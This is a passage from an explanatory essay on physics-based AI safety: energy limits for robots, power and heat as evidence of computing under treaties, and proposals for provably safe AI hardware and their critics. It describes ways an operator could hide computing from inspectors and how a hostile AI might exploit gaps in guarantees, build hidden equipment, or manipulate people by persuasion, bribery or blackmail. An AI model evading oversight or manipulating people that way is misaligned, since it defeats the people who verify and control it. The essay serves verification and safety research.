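Neither result shows that software safeguards fail often. A problem that is very hard in the worst case can still be easy in most cases, and the inequality does not establish how much information is missing or whether it matters. Young's practical point is stronger, because a limit on force does not require a definition of harm.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) gives examples of dangers that energy limits might prevent. In July 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid robot lost control during a test and damaged equipment. A former safety engineer at the robot company Figure AI has alleged in a lawsuit that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

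Young's framework is still conceptual, but existing electrical components show how such a limit could work. Suppose a 24-volt supply reaches a robot's motors only through a 12-ohm resistor. The most power that the motors can draw through it is

$$P = \frac{V^2}{4R} = \frac{24^2}{4\times12} = 12\ \text{watts}$$

and no program can change that. But 12 watts for a minute is 720 joules, which the robot could store in a spring or a spinning part and release all at once. The designer therefore has to limit storage as well as power, just as the standard for explosive gas limits capacitance.

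A hardware limit must also let the machine do its job. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because it started to pull over instead of staying stopped. A two-tonne car at walking pace has about 2,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than a thousand times the limit for the chest. An energy limit low enough to make that car harmless would prevent it from carrying passengers.

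### The least heat a computer can produce

Computers also turn energy into heat, and Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information produces a minimum amount of heat. Imagine a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box, with the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, one has to end up with the molecule on the left, wherever it was before. One can remove the partition, let the molecule roam the whole box, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A gas of one molecule in a volume $V$ has an average pressure of $kT/V$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is now the temperature. The work is therefore

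$$W = \int_{V_0/2}^{V_0}\frac{kT}{V}\,dV = kT\ln2$$

where $V_0$ is the volume of the whole box. The temperature stays the same, so the molecule keeps none of this energy on average, and all of it leaves as heat. At 300 degrees above absolute zero, or 27 °C, this comes to $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules.

No other way of erasing the bit uses less energy on average. Erasure lowers the memory's entropy by $k\ln2$, so by the second law the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. The second law is statistical, so a single erasure may use less energy, but these fluctuations average out over billions of erasures.

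A data centre that draws one gigawatt could therefore erase at most

$$\frac{10^9}{2.9\times10^{-21}} = 3.5\times10^{29}$$

bits a second. Colder chips would produce less heat per bit, but a refrigerator that moved this heat back to surroundings at 27 °C would need at least as much extra energy as the chips saved.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's B200 can do about $2.25\times10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 1,000 watts, so each operation uses about $4.4\times10^{-13}$ joules. At the limit, that energy could erase about 150 million bits. If each operation has to erase about a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum.

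Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could compute while producing arbitrarily little heat. Today's AI data centres do not work this way, but no law of physics requires them to erase information.

### Electricity as evidence of computing

If an international agreement banned very large training runs, inspectors would need evidence of how much computing each data centre had done. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the agreement could set its threshold in total operations or in operations per second. An energy limit restricts the total, and a power limit restricts the rate.

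Suppose that the threshold is $10^{26}$ operations and that inspectors know a site used no more than one megawatt for a year, or $3.2\times10^{13}$ joules. How many operations the site could have done depends on what the inspectors assume about its chips:

| Assumption | Most operations in the year |
|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, with 1,000 erasures per operation | $1.1\times10^{31}$ |
| Chips up to ten times as efficient as a B200 | $7.1\times10^{26}$ |
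| Chips no more efficient than a B200 | $7.1\times10^{25}$ |
| B200s at full power but half their peak speed | $3.6\times10^{25}$ |

Landauer's limit is the hardest to get around, but it is useless here because it allows the site 100,000 times the threshold. The last two assumptions are enough to show that the site stayed under the threshold, but either could be wrong. An unknown chip with twice the B200's efficiency could do $1.4\times10^{26}$ operations on the same electricity. The B200 can do about four times as many operations a second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an agreement would also have to define an operation. A tighter limit requires inspectors to rely more on their knowledge of hardware and less on physics.

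Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how inspectors might make a closer estimate. If $P(t)$ is the power that the chips draw and $\eta(t)$ is the number of operations they do per joule, the number of operations is

$$N = \int P(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt$$

A meter can measure $P$, but $\eta$ is much harder to determine. It depends on the type of operation, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Depending on the task and system, a chip may reach anywhere from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed.

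Inspectors could narrow this down by asking operators what their chips did, checking those declarations, and then looking for computing that the declarations do not explain. To avoid missing anything, they would assume that the chips ran efficiently, but this can cast suspicion on honest operators. If the inspectors assume 50 per cent of peak speed and an honest operator achieves only 30 per cent, the declared work leaves two-fifths of the chips' running time unexplained.

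An operator could also exploit the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers whose metered electricity use fits more than one task. The first could have done either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, but actually does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so half the computing stays hidden. Inspectors could counter this by rejecting declarations that imply such inefficient use of the servers.

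### Heat as a check on the meters

The estimate also depends on measuring all the electricity, and an operator might hide a cable or a generator. Energy conservation helps reveal hidden power, because nearly all the energy that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Cooling a 100-megawatt site with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 2.4 tonnes of water per second. If the meters show 50 megawatts but the cooling system removes 100, there must be an unmetered source of energy. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing power measurements with cooling equipment and heat emissions, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists infrared imaging as a way to find data centres from a distance.

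Measuring a site's heat gives a better upper limit on its computing than a lower limit. If inspectors have measured every way in which heat can leave, a cool building cannot contain a large data centre built from known chips. A hot building might contain a large data centre, a bakery, or servers that use a lot of power but compute very little. An operator might also send waste heat into a river or put the data centre beside a steelworks, where the two heat sources would be hard to distinguish by satellite.

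Counting chips can help with both problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using physical inspections and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips at a site, so that sites too small for a large training run need no further checks. A thousand B200s running at their peak for a year could do $7.1\times10^{25}$ operations, the same as the figure for one megawatt. Unlike a chip count, a power limit also covers chips that inspectors miss, as long as those chips are no more efficient than the ones they find.

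## Proposals to make AI provably safe by the laws of physics

A cap on energy or a limit on signal speed restrains a machine however clever its software is. Some researchers hope for the same certainty about almost anything a powerful AI might do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the premise that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or break a law of physics. They conclude that people should build hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person.

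### Hardware that demands a proof

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. Whoever writes a program attaches a formal proof that it will satisfy a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Suppose a motor winds the pendulum clock, and the motor's program must never lift the weight above a certain height. The proof would show that no sensor reading can lead the program to command a lift above that height. It doesn't matter whether the programmer is honest, or even human, because a faulty proof fails the check.

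This is practical because proofs are much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that can handle nearly all of mathematics in 300 lines of code. They expect AI to be good at finding proofs, partly because it can split a long one into pieces. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are about $10^{30}$ possible proofs of 100 symbols. Two halves that one can search for separately have only

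$$2^{50} + 2^{50} \approx 2\times10^{15}$$

candidates between them.

A provable contract applies the same kind of check to physical actions. Secure hardware inside a device tests whether a proposed action meets the contract, and the device acts only if it passes. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a device provably compliant hardware. To stop a terrorist who wants to use AI to make a virus, they would have chips run only certified AI programs, and have DNA synthesizers and drones operate only when given a proof of safety. Higher contracts would control how people may change the others, for instance by a vote, much as Lange's meta-laws limit what the laws can be.

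They don't expect to prove much about the neural networks behind today's AI, because their inner workings are too messy. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, doubts that ordinary code can compete with neural networks at the tasks networks do best. If it can't, companies will have a strong reason to keep using the networks.

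Tegmark and Omohundro say that compliant hardware would constrain software like an unchangeable law of physics, and could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is fair for a program that can act only through the chip's normal instructions. But energy conservation rules out a perpetual motion machine whatever it is made of, whereas "this chip runs only proved code" is a hedged law, which holds only as long as the chip's circuits match the design.

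To protect chips from tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect an attack and erase the chip's secret keys. They list as an unsolved problem how to prove that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They also describe an attack that someone could build into a chip at the factory, in which a hidden capacitor gains charge when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually opens a way past the chip's protections. A proof about the chip's design would not cover this capacitor, which obeys every law of physics but isn't in the design.

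They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that only provable safety is sufficient. The theorem says that a statement has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This does not follow, because the theorem shows only that the property fails in some situation that fits the axioms, and the real world may exclude that situation for a reason the axioms leave out. For example, energy conservation alone does not prove that the clock's bob will stay off the side of the case, because a cat might knock it, but that cannot happen in a house without a cat.

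A property can also have a proof that nobody will ever find. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, and the shortest proof that it can never reach a dangerous one could be too long to write down. Still, an adversary may also be unable to find any flaw in a system that nobody has proved safe.

### From a manifesto to a research programme

Any proof about a machine needs axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, made this explicit in 2024 by treating the world model as a separate part of a guarantee. For a DNA-making machine, their verifier might show that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit, but not that harm is impossible.

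David Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's plans before anyone carries them out.

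ARIA has since stopped the programme's competition for teams to develop specialised AI. In November 2025, it explained that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon exist anyway (ARIA, 2025). The agency moved the £18 million to tools for building and checking proofs.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in 2027. ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and on its *Safeguarded AI* page it announces £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. This work is useful, but it is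 far from producing hardware that cannot run unsafe AI anywhere in the world.

### Symbols and the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such plans promise proofs about the physical world, which engineers have never had. A proof is about symbols, and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that flaws in the onboard software would not make it fail, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software might cut the failure rate from 50 per cent to 40.

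The dangers people most want to exclude are also among the hardest to model. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even a perfect model would need data about a real body to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a million petabytes.

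Dickson adds that a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone would have to keep inspecting its circuits for defects and hidden changes. Ammann also treats this as an open problem, since a regulator who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He replied that nobody has to verify every possible machine, because engineers can design machines that are easy to verify. He added that verification doesn't always require simulation. His example was a simple oscillator, like the clock's pendulum without friction. Instead of calculating its motion moment by moment, one can prove that its energy stays constant, which limits its swing over any length of time.

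Engineers extend this method to other systems by looking for a quantity $V$ that never rises. They need a threshold $c$ such that

$$V \le c \text{ at the start}, \qquad V > c \text{ in every unsafe state}, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} \le 0$$

A system that meets these conditions can never become unsafe. For the damped pendulum, one can use the energy itself, because

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -m\gamma\dot q^2 \le 0$$

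Nobody could find $V$ by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann hopes that AI can find such quantities and that a small, trusted program can check them.

This method lacks one advantage of energy conservation, because showing that $V$ never rises requires knowing the system's dynamical law, including everything that acts on the system. If an elbow knocks the pendulum and raises $E$, the proof no longer applies. The balance equation accounts for such knocks, but most quantities engineers might choose for $V$ have no such equation.

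### Is known physics enough?

Dickson had also said that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro disagreed about physics, citing Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. According to Omohundro, these theories are reliable up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts per particle, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. A hostile AI would have to get beyond these conditions before it could exploit unknown physics, and he thinks known physics can be used to work out how much time and energy that would take.

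One reader offered to bet against this, arguing that a conflict between the Standard Model and experiment could go unnoticed in turbulence or in most materials, because nobody can calculate what the model implies for them. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and take many of their numbers from measurements. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out which kinds of ice form under pressure.

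Another reader agreed with Omohundro about the physics. Physicists know how quarks form nuclei, how nuclei and electrons form atoms, and roughly what each simplification leaves out. Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in 100 million. This reader expected that unlimited computing power would be enough to calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model alone, but probably agreed with the first reader that none of this makes formal verification viable.

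The known laws of physics may cover everything that happens in a data centre and still not help anyone predict what the data centre will do. Conservation laws can be applied without predicting its behaviour in detail, but they limit only a few quantities, such as energy and momentum. To show that a crane won't collapse, for example, an engineer also needs to know the strength of its steel, which is measured by pulling samples until they break.

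### How much do narrow guarantees achieve?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces the question of whether an AI system is safe with the question of whether the model is accurate enough. Anyone who doubts the system's safety might do better to list the possible dangers and examine each one directly. On this view, proving that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

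One reply to Dickson was that such a proof is unnecessary. A DNA synthesizer could be designed not to make certain known pathogens, which is much easier to specify and check than what a sequence would do to a human body. Other proposals of this kind include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area.

There is good evidence that narrow guarantees can work. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification says. Ammann reports that a US military research programme put verified components such as seL4 into real systems, including a helicopter that carries people, and that they withstood sustained attacks by testers.

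But a narrow guarantee leaves many dangers uncovered. A machine that won't make any pathogen on a list might still make one that isn't listed. A proof that a computer rejects wrong passwords doesn't protect against someone who persuades an employee to reveal the right one. So the two sides disagree less about what engineers can prove than about how many serious dangers such proofs would cover.

### Where an adversary would attack

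A guarantee based on physics combines a physical bound, bridging assumptions and a safety specification. For the pendulum clock, the bound is that the bob can't reach the side of the case without another 0.058 joules of energy. The bridging assumptions are that the hook holds, the rod keeps its length and nothing supplies that energy. The specification is that the bob must not touch the case.

Harm requires a failure in at least one of these, so its probability is at most the sum

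$$P(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{bound}} + P_{\text{bridge}} + P_{\text{spec}}$$

where the terms are the chances that the bound is false, that a bridging assumption fails, and that something harmful happens which the specification allows. Suppose that over a year they are one in a trillion, one in 100 and one in 50. The total is 3 per cent, and it would still be 3 per cent if physicists proved the bound beyond all doubt.

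An adversary makes the imbalance worse. If a bridging assumption fails in one situation out of a million, a device that meets a hundred new situations a year will probably work for thousands of years. An adversary that can try a million situations has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure, even if it picks them at random. The same search would not turn up a violation of energy conservation if that law has no exceptions.

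Rowhammer, an attack that Omohundro himself mentions, is a practical example of this. A proof about a program normally assumes that each bit in memory keeps its value until the program changes it. In most memory chips, though, certain patterns of access to one row can flip bits in the rows beside it, and attackers have used this to discover secret keys. The attack works within the laws of physics by exploiting the difference between a real memory chip and its digital description.

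Omohundro would add the chip's electromagnetism to the description and then prove which memory access patterns are safe. That could stop Rowhammer, though the new proof would assume that the improved description leaves out nothing else an attacker could use.

An adversary can also look for harm that the specification permits. Someone who wants to ruin the clock can stop the pendulum by removing energy, instead of adding energy to drive the bob into the case.

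### A sealed computer that sends text

Suppose an AI system runs on a computer in a sealed room. A cable supplies at most 1,000 watts, pipes carry away the heat, and a single line sends out text. If that limit holds and the room contains no other source of energy, the machine cannot release more than 1,000 joules a second for long. A physical component can enforce the limit, as Young proposed, whatever the software does.

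A 100-character message contains 800 bits. If the line uses about a billionth of a joule per bit, which is a rough guess, the message carries 0.8 millionths of a joule. The clock's bob needs more than 70,000 times that much energy to reach the side of its case.

Now suppose the message goes to a dam, whose operators obey it and open the gates. If a million tonnes of water fall 50 metres, they release

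$$mgh = 10^9\times9.8\times50 \approx 4.9\times10^{11}\ \text{joules}$$

The computer would take more than 15 years to draw that much electricity. Energy is conserved at every step, because the water already had this energy when the message arrived.

A spark in a coal mine can also set off an explosion with far more energy than its own. Limiting the spark's energy works because weak sparks almost never ignite methane, but text has no energy threshold below which it is almost always harmless. "Keep the gates open" and "Keep the gates shut" have the same number of letters and take practically the same energy to send, so an energy limit that allows one also allows the other.

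One could limit information instead of energy. Even a limit of 100 characters, with 95 different characters to choose from, allows about $6\times10^{197}$ possible messages, far too many for anyone to examine. If the system could answer only yes or no, people could think through both answers beforehand. But a wrong "yes" to whether a bridge is safe can still kill people, and such a system can't do most of what people want from AI.

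Ruling out harm from a text channel therefore requires a world model that includes whoever or whatever receives the text. Another reader of Dickson's essay gave an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, because the proof would need a description of that database, including its bugs.

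Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to protect the dam. If its gates were provably compliant hardware, they would stay shut until they received a proof that opening them was safe, whatever the operators had read. The dam is the right place for a guarantee because engineers can describe it much better than they can describe everyone who might receive a message.

However, this protects only systems that have such hardware. Omohundro expects a dangerous period in which a lot of older equipment is still in use. When another reader suggested that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, he agreed that the problem was potentially huge. He said his long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

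Another difficulty is that no contract controls what people do after reading a message. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AGI could manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. This is one reason they want contracts to guard the most dangerous facilities, so that no small group can open them.

### Proofs become cheap

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. They were right, if anything too cautious. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

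Proofs about software have also become easier to produce. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude did this by turning fuzzing tests into theorems. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries this way.

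Claude proved that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed check, for any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also fixed bugs it found on the way. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

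According to *Pre-QED* (2026), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines but needs essentially no human review, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for AI, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof the AI produces.

Similar methods work on the layers beneath such libraries. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof about xv6, a small operating system. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and AI agents helped write it. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof for a processor design, and people reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions.

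These results strongly support Tegmark and Omohundro on a point that was still a forecast in 2023, when they wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to verify code without human help. They also count against Dickson's expectation that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence. But Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, and thought it would be harder to model the world and define what counts as safe.

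The proofs for the 123 libraries still depend on premises of that kind. The test program and the theorem have to express what people mean by correct behaviour, and a library can pass its test and still have other bugs. The mathematical model of the processor and Linux also has to match real machines. It covers programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory.

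AI is less reliable at writing models and specifications than at writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

They also show how a valid proof can be worthless. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is $9\times5=45$). The system translated the claim into Lean but specified that $x$ was a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

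Human experts also find this part hard. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main bottleneck for people was getting the basic definitions into a form they could check by eye. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

A mistake in an unproved layer can reach users even if every proof is valid. The formally verified cryptographic library libcrux gave wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components, and Symbolic Software (2026) criticises its makers. Bhargavan (2026), whose company develops the library, stresses in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* the need to state exactly what is verified, against which specification and on what assumptions.

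When a program controls a machine in the physical world, even finding out whether it worked can be difficult. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now write robot programs easily, but trustworthy evidence about what those programs do is still hard to get. In one comparison of 13 AI systems that judge whether a robot has completed its task, the best scored 77 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50. In another study, about a quarter of the apparent failures involved a test that contradicted the robot's instructions or required something not mentioned in them.

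Proofs that were easy to produce would still make the dam safer. AI could verify the software that moves the gates, and perhaps the processor it runs on. But before anyone could prove that a command to open the gates was safe, engineers would have to measure how much water the river below can carry, and someone would have to check that nobody was camping on its banks.
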